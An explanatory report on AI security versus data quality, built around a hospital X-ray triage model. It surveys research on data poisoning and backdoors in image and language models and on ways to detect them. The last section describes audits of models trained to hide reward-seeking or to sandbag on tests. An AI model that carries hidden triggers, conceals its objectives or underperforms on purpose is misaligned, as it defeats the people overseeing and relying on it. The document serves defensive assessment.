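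Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) apply the same criterion to AI as a whole in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They call it a safety problem when a chatbot gives wrong medical advice because of limits in its training data and a user relies on it, and a security problem when an attacker tricks the chatbot into producing disinformation. By this criterion, the mislabelled and pale X-rays are safety or data quality problems, and the flipped labels and planted images are security problems.

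People usually discover a failure before they know whether anyone intended it. The hospital's doctors would first notice that the model had missed some cases of pneumonia, which any of the four collections could have caused. Finding the cause might take weeks, if the hospital could find it at all. If the security team waited for proof of an attack, the logs might be overwritten before it started investigating. The team therefore has to investigate some bad data that turn out not to involve an attacker.

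A second objection is that one control, such as rereading a sample of labels, can serve both security and data quality. According to ETSI, "data integrity is not only a security issue", and techniques for assessing data quality for performance, transparency or ethics also apply to security assurance. ETSI says that data processing, which includes cleaning and labelling, gives the greatest opportunity for harmful changes, whether through poisoning or human error. It kept the sentence about data integrity when it reissued the report in January 2025 as ETSI TR 104 048.

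ETSI's sentence is less of a concession than it sounds, because its report defines integrity in the accuracy sense, and accuracy obviously matters to people other than security staff. The report also goes further and expects security measures to improve performance, and the reverse. That holds for rereading labels, but it is too general. Signing hash values does nothing for a model that learned from honest mistakes, and correcting those mistakes does nothing to keep an intruder out. (How well ordinary quality checks find data that somebody has poisoned with care is a matter for experiments.)

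Under data security, the guidance from ASD's ACSC covers accidental duplicates, missing descriptions of the data and statistical bias as well as deliberate poisoning. Its advice on bias includes regular audits and representative training data, so an assessor who followed it would ask about the patients under 40, whom even ISO's definition of integrity leaves out. The guidance gives little explanation of why these problems are security risks, except that they can make AI systems less accurate.

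Schneier argues that a system that fails to guarantee the accuracy of its data has had an integrity breach even if nobody manipulated the data, just as a website that leaves personal data exposed has had a privacy breach even if nobody looked. Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (2025) lists Facebook's 2021 global outage, which a single mistaken command set off, as an example of an integrity failure.

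However, the comparison with privacy supports a weaker conclusion. Exposed data count as a breach because somebody without permission could have read them. The equivalent for integrity is data that somebody without permission could have changed, which excludes incorrect labels that were stored securely. *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, another Schneier on Security article, describes preventing modification as "the security angle" and treats accuracy, completeness and quality as further parts of integrity. That comes close to saying that integrity is broader than security.

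### Why the cause still matters

People who prefer the intent criterion can accept that controls overlap and still say that guarding against accidents differs from guarding against attackers. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message m that Alice sends to Bob. If Alice is only worried about noise on the line, she can add a checksum, CRC(m), a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes it, and a mismatch shows that the line has garbled something. But an eavesdropper, Eve, can change the message and compute a matching checksum, because the calculation is public. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, MAC(m, k), which also depends on a secret key k that only she and Bob know.

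The authentication code would catch nearly all line noise too, so here the security control covers accidents while the accident control does not cover attacks. This is why a threat model, an account of who might attack and what they could do, has no counterpart in ordinary data quality work. Noise doesn't respond to the checks, but attackers who learn that the hospital rereads 1,000 X-rays can plant so few that it will probably miss them. (Neither code tells Bob whether what Alice wrote was true. For that he would need to know something about her subject.)

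Tests differ for the same reason. If the mistakes are honest, the hospital can reread 1,000 X-rays to estimate the overall error rate to within about one percentage point, then decide whether that rate is good enough. The same test is almost useless for detecting planted images, which hardly affect the average, so a security tester has to look for the worst case. The work can also be organised differently for the two problems. Microsoft's guide for ranking the severity of AI security issues, by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), is built around the taxonomy of attacks, and an honest labelling mistake has no obvious place in it.

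Duties to report an incident can also depend on its cause. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may have to notify a regulator when a breach of security leads to the accidental or unlawful alteration of personal data, so the duty does not depend purely on intent. The hospital would have to consider this duty if an intruder flipped labels that it could link to patients. There is no breach of security if tired annotators got the labels wrong, although rules on medical devices may require a report once a patient comes to harm.

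Much of this argument is about what to call a failure that has already happened, but a security assessor mostly looks for failures that could happen. Before the hospital starts using its system, the assessor checks whether somebody could flip 3,000 labels without anyone noticing. If somebody could, the system should fail the assessment, even if every label is correct today. Otherwise, the assessor can pass it with honest mistakes still in the labels and leave those to somebody else. The assessor can decide this without knowing anybody's intentions, so the first objection matters more for investigating incidents than for assessing systems.

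There is an exception, because safety flaws can become security risks, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the faulty scanner has led the model to give low scores to very pale X-rays. Anyone who knew this and could edit an image on its way to the model would only need to make it paler for the patient to be overlooked. Nobody attacked the training data, but the bad data left a weakness that an attacker could use, so the assessor has a security reason to care about this flaw. The same reason would not apply to 3,000 scattered mistakes that make the model slightly worse for everyone in ways nobody can predict.

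### Security as a part of quality

Data quality specialists already treat some security properties as part of quality. ISO/IEC 25012 (ISO/IEC, 2008) sets out fifteen characteristics of data quality, including confidentiality and availability. It doesn't list integrity by name, but it does list accuracy and completeness, the two words that define integrity in ISO/IEC 27000. The companion standard ISO/IEC 25024 (ISO/IEC, 2015) provides measures for confidentiality, availability and recoverability in the same chapter as measures for consistency and credibility.

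ISO/IEC 25012 describes data quality characteristics from two points of view. Inherent quality concerns the data themselves, such as whether a label is right. System-dependent quality concerns the computers that hold the data, such as whether staff can recover the data after a crash. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25012* suggests that this distinction lets a project separate problems with data from problems with the platform. The division is close to the one between the radiologist's work and the IT department's, although both kinds of problem fall under quality.

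ISO/IEC 25010, the general quality model for software, does something similar for whole systems. It lists security as one characteristic among several, next to reliability and maintainability. It places confidentiality and integrity under security but availability under reliability, and it defines integrity in terms of unauthorised modification. ISO and IEC use the accuracy sense of integrity in their information security standard and the tampering sense in their software quality standard, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect.

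ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) adapts that model to AI systems. It adds robustness under reliability and intervenability under security. Intervenability means that an operator can step in soon enough to prevent harm. The standard also adds transparency, the property closest to explainability, but places it under usability, so the model gives little support for including explainability in the security assessment.

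A property's inclusion in these lists settles little about who should assess it. Under ISO/IEC 25012, a leak of the hospital's X-rays would lower their data quality, even though a model trained on them would be exactly as good as before. Nobody would conclude that radiologists should investigate the leak, and it is just as hard to conclude from the word "accuracy" in ISO/IEC 27000 that security staff should reread the X-rays.

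ISO/IEC 5259-2 (2024) is the most useful of these standards for the hospital's actual problem, because it sets out how to measure data quality for machine learning. It takes over characteristics such as accuracy, completeness and consistency from ISO/IEC 25012. It then adds others that matter for training, among them balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness. (Article 10 of the EU's AI Act turns some of the same qualities into legal requirements for high-risk systems.) The standard attaches measures to each characteristic, and many of them are ratios. For labels, the simplest such measure would be:

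label accuracy = (number of correct labels) ÷ (number of labels checked)

If radiologists could check all 100,000 X-rays, the collection with honest mistakes and the one with flipped labels would both score 0.97 for label accuracy. The collection with pale X-rays would score a perfect 1 because its labels are right, though a measure of balance applied to brightness would reveal the problem. The collection with planted images would score 0.9997. A hospital that accepted any collection above 0.99 would reject the one with honest mistakes and accept the one with the backdoor.

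## Do data quality checks catch deliberately poisoned data?

Suppose an auditor rereads 500 X-rays drawn at random from the hospital's 100,000. If 3% of the labels are wrong through carelessness, the auditor can expect to find 15 of them, which is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. Now suppose an attacker has also planted 250 poisoned images. The auditor can expect the sample to include 500 × 250 ÷ 100,000 = 1.25 of them, and the chance that it includes none is about 29%:

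(1 − 250/100,000)^500 ≈ 0.29

Drawing one or two poisoned images might not help the auditor much. The number of honest mistakes in a sample like this commonly varies by about four in either direction, so an auditor who found 16 mistakes instead of the expected 15 would have no reason to suspect poisoning. The auditor would have to reread about 1,200 X-rays to have a 95% chance of drawing even one poisoned image, and nearly the whole collection to find all 250.

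These images would hardly change label accuracy, just as the 30 X-rays with a square in the corner hardly changed it, because every image counts equally. But an attacker can choose 250 images that all teach the model the same thing, and so do a lot of harm to a few patients.

The calculation also assumes that a radiologist who sees a poisoned image will recognise it, which probably overstates the auditor's chances. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the labels correct and makes small changes to the images. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected the products of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the clean-label poisons. If the hospital's auditor did equally badly, the chance of noticing none of the 250 poisoned images would be about 84%.

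### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The team, mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, asked whether an attacker needs to control a certain share of the training data or only a certain number of documents. Larger models train on more text, so if the share mattered, poisoning the largest ones would take an impractical amount of planted material.

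They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training), and generally gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish. They trained 72 models in all, three for each set-up.

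The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. When they taught a model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, the attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

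Many data quality measures are ratios, so the same number of poisoned items lowers the score less in a larger collection. With 250 poisoned items, a collection of 100,000 scores 99.75% and a collection of 10 million scores 99.9975%. If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned items rather than their share, it works just as well on the larger collection, despite the higher score.

However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may take more poisoned documents. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors put in at the start survive the safety training that developers normally add later. Their experiments also used text, and the number of poisoned images an attacker would need for a particular X-ray model could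 be quite different. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes an insider who slips about 250 poisoned images into a radiology collection of a million, but that case is hypothetical.

### Ordinary filters for web text

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, whereas developers usually filter web text first. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much poisoned text would get through such filters. They imagined an attacker who posts comments automatically on other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced the comments in copies of web pages with planted text, then ran the pages through the filters that the developers of an open language model use.

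Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. The planted text survived extraction from the page in 71.9% of cases. Then came filters for features such as length and repetition, for English, and for writing quality, which together let 5.5% of the remaining pages through. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

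At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the final dataset. Commenting software makes this feasible.

Graf and colleagues found that the filters removed 94.5% of poisoned pages and 92.8% of pages with ordinary comments, which is not a significant difference. Discarding most pages of this kind, poisoned or not, doesn't make the filters a good security control, because an attacker can make up for the lost pages by posting more.

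Removing duplicate documents made no difference to the survival of poisoned data. It can work against attackers who reuse the same content. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tested this on a database that a model consults when answering, rather than on training data. The defence compared hash values and deleted repeated images. This badly weakened an attack that planted the same image several times, but had no effect on one that made each image slightly different.

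Graf and colleagues also tried having a model rewrite the text, as some developers do to improve its quality. Rewriting removed the poison from gibberish like that used by Souly and colleagues, but kept about two-thirds of planted claims that read like normal opinions, such as that one company's aircraft are better than another's. So a quality step can stop a crude attack and let a more natural one through. (Such claims may not do much in the end. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, fine-tuning reduced the effect from between 11 and 19 percentage points to about 3.)

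### Misinformation in medical models

Planted medical claims can be false in ways a doctor would recognise, so they are bad data by any definition. Alber, Oermann and colleagues published a study of such claims in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. TechSpot reports that they used the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and targeted three medical fields, including general medicine and neurosurgery. According to NYU Langone, Oermann's hospital, they added false AI-written medical text, and corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8%.

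The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, the public sets of questions that developers use to compare models. This differs from the X-ray collections, where the test labels contained the same mistakes as the training labels. Here, a benchmark could miss the poisoning even if all its answers were correct, because a broad test may not cover the few topics an attacker has chosen.

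A doctor who read the planted articles would probably object to them, so expert review would work if it were feasible. But *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes full screening by experts as impractical and prohibitively expensive at this scale.

Alber, Oermann and colleagues therefore checked the model's answers instead of its training data. Their program flags claims that don't match a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines this share with the share of flags that were correct, was 85.7%, so about one flag in five was a false alarm.

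The check works the same way whether a falsehood came from an attacker, a mistake on a website or the model itself. It is a quality check that also serves as a fairly good security control. But it would be no use for the hospital's triage model, because an urgency score is not a claim that anyone can look up.

### Traits hidden in clean data

In some experiments, even an expert with unlimited time would find nothing wrong with the data. Cloud and colleagues reported these in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning. They asked a "teacher" model with a trait, such as a love of cats, to continue sequences of random numbers, and kept only the answers that contained nothing but properly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of those answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose cats more often than it had before fine-tuning.

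The filter was strict and removed between 23% and 38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). In the original experiments, the teacher passed the trait to the student only if both started from the same base model or from models that behaved alike. This condition may not always hold, as Vo and colleagues cite later work in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried a trait between models of different designs.

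A small part of the data seems to cause the effect. Teachers with different favourite animals mostly choose the same numbers when they continue the same sequence. If the few numbers on which they differ are hidden from the student during training, the effect largely disappears. However, an auditor who receives a finished dataset is unlikely to have the other teachers needed to find those numbers.

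*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tests data attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. For one model with a preference for dogs, removing the highest-ranked examples brought the preference below its level in the untrained student. The same method worked less well on the same model for elephants, and on another model ranking whole examples was close to useless except for dogs. Assessors also have to suspect a particular behaviour before they can use data attribution to trace it.

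Researchers dispute how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the standing instructions given to the model. One student model named wolves in 9% of answers before training and up to 50% afterwards, but in only about 13% when they removed the instructions it had trained with.

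Vo and colleagues, who also used LoRA, found the trait harder to get rid of. They repeated the procedure ten times, training a fresh copy of the base model each time on numbers from the previous student. A preference for owls fell from 100% of answers in the teacher to 56% in the first student and 21% in the tenth, while the base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These rates may not be typical, because they picked two of their three starting teachers partly because most of those teachers' answers passed the filter. When they removed the standing instructions, the tenth students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the teacher's direction.

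The results of Nief and colleagues suggest that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to attack a model. It still shows that an auditor cannot find every harmful influence by inspecting content, since the numbers were acceptable answers to the question asked. The transfer can also happen without anyone intending it, so by the intent criterion it could be a safety problem or a security problem. An auditor would benefit most from knowing which model wrote the data and whether the student shared its base model.

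### Error cleaning compared with poison detection

Developers of image models have tools for finding wrong labels without rereading every image. One widely used method is Confident Learning. It trains a model, asks it about images that it did not train on, and flags labels that the model finds implausible. It assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class, as *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) explains:

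p(given label | true label, image) = p(given label | true label)

For the hospital, this would mean that every X-ray showing pneumonia is equally likely to be mislabeled. Careless annotators might come close to that, but an attacker who picks the most useful X-rays to mislabel would not.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, compared Confident Learning with poison detectors on the same data. Their test attack, FLIP, changes labels but not images. It changed 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The resulting model classified 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer, and lost only about three percentage points of accuracy on normal pictures.

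The attack changed 3% of the labels, the same as the share of honest mistakes in the hospital's collection. A buyer who rejected any collection with more than 1% of its labels wrong would probably reject the poisoned one, and so avoid the attack without suspecting it.

A developer who kept the data and tried to clean it would do less well. On two of the four class pairs that Dey and Islam attacked, Confident Learning was better than their own audit at ranking changed labels above unchanged ones. Yet when they deleted the suspicious examples and retrained the model on one pair, dogs and cats, Confident Learning left 2.6 times as much of the attack in place as their audit did. They also found that, past a certain point, catching more poison stopped reducing the attack's success. A security assessor therefore needs to know how the model behaves after retraining, as well as the detector's score.

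Dey and Islam's most practical finding is that a simple check for poisoned labels worked far better when it compared pictures using a model that had not been trained on those labels. The check tests whether a picture has the same label as the pictures most similar to it. On dogs and cats, they measured the chance that the check would rank a changed label as more suspicious than an unchanged one, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. The result was 0.546 with a model trained on the poisoned labels and 0.967 with a public model that had never seen them. The poisoned model had learned to treat the attacker's labels as normal, and a model trained on honest but systematic mistakes might well treat those mistakes as normal too. Using an independent model to measure similarity looks like good practice for finding both poisoned labels and honest mistakes.

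With the public model, the best audit deleted 6% of the data in the truck and deer test. The resulting model was more accurate and safer than the one produced using an established poison detector, which deleted 20%. On the three other pairs, about a quarter of the attack survived, and an attacker who knew about the audit could get past it.

Label checks are little help against clean-label poison, which is poisoned data with correct labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, recommends label audits for mislabelled poison and other methods for clean-label poison, such as examining how a model represents the images. *VDC* (2023) observed that methods for finding labelling mistakes and methods for finding poison each worked well only on their own problem, and proposed one tool for both.

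### Outliers and known examples

Another common quality check looks for outliers, meaning items unlike the rest. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text on poisoned examples that resembled ordinary contributions. Most configurations of the detectors found none of the poisoned examples.

*Train in Vain* (2026) tested detectors on computer code that still works after poisoning, so running the code would not reveal a problem. The purpose was to deter people from training on code without permission, but the task for a detector is the same. With 1% of the dataset poisoned, four detectors did as follows:

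| Detector | Poisoned samples flagged | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 6% | 7% |
| Activation clustering | 13% | 14% |
| KillBadCode | 38% | 24% |
| DeCoMa | 49% | 42% |

The first two flagged clean code slightly more often than poisoned code, so picking samples at random would have done as well. DeCoMa found the most poison, but in a dataset of 100,000 samples it would have discarded over 40,000 clean ones to remove 490 of the 1,000 poisoned ones. This would have reduced the share of poisoned samples only from 1% to 0.9%.

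Han and colleagues got much better results by giving their detector, SAGE, a few examples that experts had confirmed as poisoned and some confirmed as clean. SAGE compares every other image with these and flags the ones that most resemble the poisoned examples. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean-label poisons aimed at a single target image, it found at least 480 of them while discarding less than 2% of the training data. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time.

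The first few examples can be hard to get. A hospital that has just discovered an attack might have them, but one that is buying a dataset usually won't. Other detectors don't need them and rely instead on a trusted set of images that somebody has verified as clean. Han and colleagues report that five such detectors failed badly when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned, and for one of them a single poisoned image in 100 was enough. Since inspectors miss most clean-label poison, a set that people have checked only by eye may not be trustworthy.

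*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned pictures that decides how much to remove without knowing how much poison there is. *RPP* (2026) offers a certified detector, with a mathematical guarantee under stated conditions, that is meant to work even when some classes are much rarer than others. That would suit X-ray collections, in which many diseases are rare. For now, though, anyone who claims a detector works has to specify the attack, and no assessor can test for every attack.

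### What provenance records add

Checks on the source of data can catch some poison that content checks miss. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures later. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, by buying expired domains on the list. If the publisher had also listed a hash of each picture, users could have detected any replacement, even if the new picture looked harmless.

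A hash value gives no protection against poison that was already in the data when the publisher first collected it, such as planted comments. For these, Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anybody can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what people have added. These ideas are sensible, but Graf and colleagues did not test how much poison they would stop.

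Provenance records are perhaps most useful once somebody has found a suspicious item. Suppose the hospital's X-rays came from 50 suppliers, each of whom sent 2,000, and all 250 poisoned images came from one of them. Knowing this structure hardly improves the first sample. If the auditor takes ten X-rays from each supplier instead of 500 at random, the chance of missing the poison only falls from 29% to about 26%. But if the auditor does notice one odd image and looks up its source, another 100 X-rays from the same supplier should contain 12 or 13 more. Without the records, another 100 X-rays from the whole collection would probably contain none. (This again assumes that the auditor can recognise the poison. If only a forensic test can, the records show where to spend money on it.)

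The same records would help if the supplier's errors were accidental, caused by something like a badly set scanner or a faulty labelling program. The quality assessor could trace the errors to their source and ask for corrected data. The security assessor would use the records to find out who could have added or changed the images, and to collect confirmed examples for a detector like SAGE. The hospital needs only one set of records for both assessors, provided it protects them from tampering.

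The results of a quality check are harder to reuse in a security assessment. A poor score is worth passing on to the security assessor, because the FLIP attack would have produced one. But a good score is not evidence that the data are free of poison, since 250 planted images barely change it. To claim that, the hospital needs separate evidence, such as records of who could alter the data and tests of the retrained model against named attacks.

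## Does understanding a model help to secure it?

An assessor who cannot find poison in the training data can look for its effects in the finished model. Sometimes that is the only option, for example if the hospital bought its triage model from a company that won't share the training X-rays. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, had such buyers in mind when it started TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors in trained models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's results.

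This kind of inspection is a security control if the hospital rejects models that fail it, and it is evidence if the assessor uses the findings to support a verdict. Either way, its value depends on how many backdoors it finds that ordinary testing would miss and how many clean models it wrongly flags.

### How inspection can reveal a backdoor

As a neural network processes an X-ray, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next. If a small square in the corner of the X-ray changes the final score, it must also change some activations. An assessor who already suspects the square can run a few hundred X-rays through the model with and without it, then subtract the average activations without the square from the average with it. The result is the direction in which the square pushes the activations. The assessor can then score any new X-ray by how far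 its activations lie in that direction. Researchers call this detector a linear probe.

The TrojAI evaluators trained probes on 40 language models with planted backdoors. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a bad item above a good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the probe on the best layer, the average AUC was 0.935. It was 0.998 for backdoors trained to give the attacker's response straight after the trigger, and 0.865 for those trained to give it at any later point.

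However, the evaluators trained these probes on examples containing the trigger, which an assessor rarely has. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites AUCs above 0.99 for probes trained without such examples, on general pairs of contrasting prompts. But even these probes respond only when somebody enters the trigger, so they might raise an alarm when an attacker uses the square but would have nothing to detect in an earlier inspection.

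Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to do without the trigger altogether. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect normally works. It doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, because none of those prompts sets it off. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for the ones on which the two disagree:

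score of a prompt = sum over all layers of (1 − cos(a, b))

Here a and b are the two models' activations at a layer, and cos is 1 when they point in the same direction. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user enthusiastically praised Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this behavior scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while prompts that came close without triggering it scored 3.7 above. The near matches matter more in practice because an assessor who doesn't know the trigger is much more likely to try something close to it than the trigger itself.

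The method works better on some models than on others. On a scale where 1 means that all the relevant prompts are at the top of the list, it scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter model, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model that reacted to one fixed marker, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The prompts also slightly favoured the method, because Haselhorst and colleagues asked for a few topics close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would include such topics.

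Another approach, trigger inversion, works backwards from what an attacker might want. For the hospital, that could be a low urgency score for patients with pneumonia. A program adds a random patch to a set of X-rays that show pneumonia, then repeatedly checks the scores and adjusts the patch to lower them. Hiding pneumonia from a clean model should take a large patch. If a small square does so on nearly every X-ray, the model may well have a backdoor, and the square gives the assessor a rough picture of the trigger.

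This is harder for text, because a program can't change a word slightly the way it can darken a pixel. BAIT, a scanner from one of the TrojAI teams, therefore searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. A backdoored language model has learned that response so firmly that it tends to complete it when given the first word, even after an innocent prompt. BAIT tries every entry in the model's vocabulary as the first word and flags the model if some continuation has a suspiciously high probability at every step. Its average AUC was 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, compared with 0.61 for five older methods that the team adapted.

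A scanner may not need to recover a backdoor's exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words also set off the backdoors it studied. But some image backdoors respond only to a precise pattern, which trigger inversion can miss.

Reading a model's features is the approach that comes closest to understanding it. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so its activation means little to a person. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often name these features. The TrojAI evaluators trained sparse autoencoders on two question-answering models, one clean and one backdoored, and found features for quantities, past time and music.

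They did not find the backdoor, which the word "playfully" triggered. They compared the features active in text containing "playfully", text containing the harmless word "talkative", and text containing neither. In several layers, the backdoored model showed less overlap between triggered and ordinary text than the clean model. But it also showed less overlap between different sets of harmless text, so the trigger could not be the reason.

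*LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Its features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, although the researchers knew what the triggers were. They also found that a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the behaviour, so an assessor can't assume that switching it off will disable the backdoor.

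### What TrojAI achieved

TrojAI ran as a series of contests. Evaluators prepared clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors to run on models they had not seen. Two main strategies emerged, trigger inversion and weight analysis. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, provided the assessor has other models to compare them with. On large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect this way.

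Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful of the two. These are the best results that any of three teams achieved with it:

| Task of the inspected models | Rounds | Best AUC per round |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Language tasks before the LLM round | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Finding objects in images | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Acting in a simulated world | 2 | 1.00 in both |
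| Cybersecurity | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

The hospital's model most resembles the image classifiers. An AUC of 0.91 means that if an assessor inspected one backdoored and one clean model, the clean one would look more suspicious about one time in eleven. That is far better than ordinary testing, which a backdoored model passes. But the table includes only the rounds, more than half of the total, in which the teams applied trigger inversion successfully. Detectors also tended to fit the peculiarities of a round, and adapting one from images to language took a lot of extra work.

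The perfect score for large language models is hard to square with the report's executive summary, which calls these models a "security crisis" and says that they make traditional detection methods obsolete. The explanation probably lies in the kind of backdoor in that round. Each one linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response and worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later took four detectors with perfect scores and ran them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and in the worst case detection was roughly as good as guessing. (Older question-answering models showed no such collapse. There, weaker backdoors typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05.)

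Model size is a further limit. The report lists models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas that TrojAI did not properly cover, and many language models in use are far larger. It also describes removing a backdoor without harming the model as unsolved, so for now the safest response to a positive scan is to reject the model, if the hospital can do without it.

### Clean models that look backdoored

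False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. One cause is natural trojans, Reese and colleagues' term for shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a patch of grass then acts much like a planted trigger. In object detection, some patches fool models with no planted trojan more than half the time. The planted triggers that one team reconstructed often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, so success rate alone could not distinguish planted triggers from natural ones.

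A security assessor shouldn't dismiss these alarms, because an attacker could also exploit a natural trojan, such as the weakness for pale X-rays. But the scan alone doesn't show that anyone planted the trojan it found.

Microsoft's scanner for language models, Trigger in the Haystack, has a better record on false alarms. Language models tend to memorise their training text, so the scanner gets the model to leak fragments of poisoned examples, then checks which fragments change the model's output and internal attention as a trigger would. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It was also tested on six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, and reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

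Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would still make no mistakes on 13 of them about half the time. If that were the true rate, and 10 of the 1,000 models on the market had backdoors, the scanner would correctly flag about 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 50 of the other 990. Only about 15% of its alarms would be right. A clean result would be more informative, because it would lower the chance that a given model had a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800, but only for backdoors like the ones in the test.

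It may miss other kinds. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model. Combining the two methods strengthened the signs, so a hospital could reasonably run both.

Some detectors don't look inside the model. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes one that compares the meaning of a model's answers with that of normal answers. The detector caught 85% of the bad answers with no false alarms, but the researchers tested it on only one model.

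### Auditors with and without interpretability tools

Scanners look for a particular kind of flaw, whereas investigators in an auditing exercise know only that a model may be hiding something and have to work out what. Anthropic ran a well-known exercise of this kind in March 2025. Its researchers trained a language model to pursue high scores from the system that graded it in training, and to conceal this. Four teams with different access to the model then investigated it without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

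That was an encouraging result for auditing, but four attempts are too few to separate the effect of interpretability tools from that of access to the training data. The same people can't repeat the exercise with different tools, because they now know the answer. The exercise also included no innocent models made to look suspicious, so it did not test for false alarms.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five language models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly in tests of their abilities, and three were harmless. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to tell which was which from the models' answers, from prompting and from probes on their activations. It correctly identified one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly classified all three harmless models as sandbagging.

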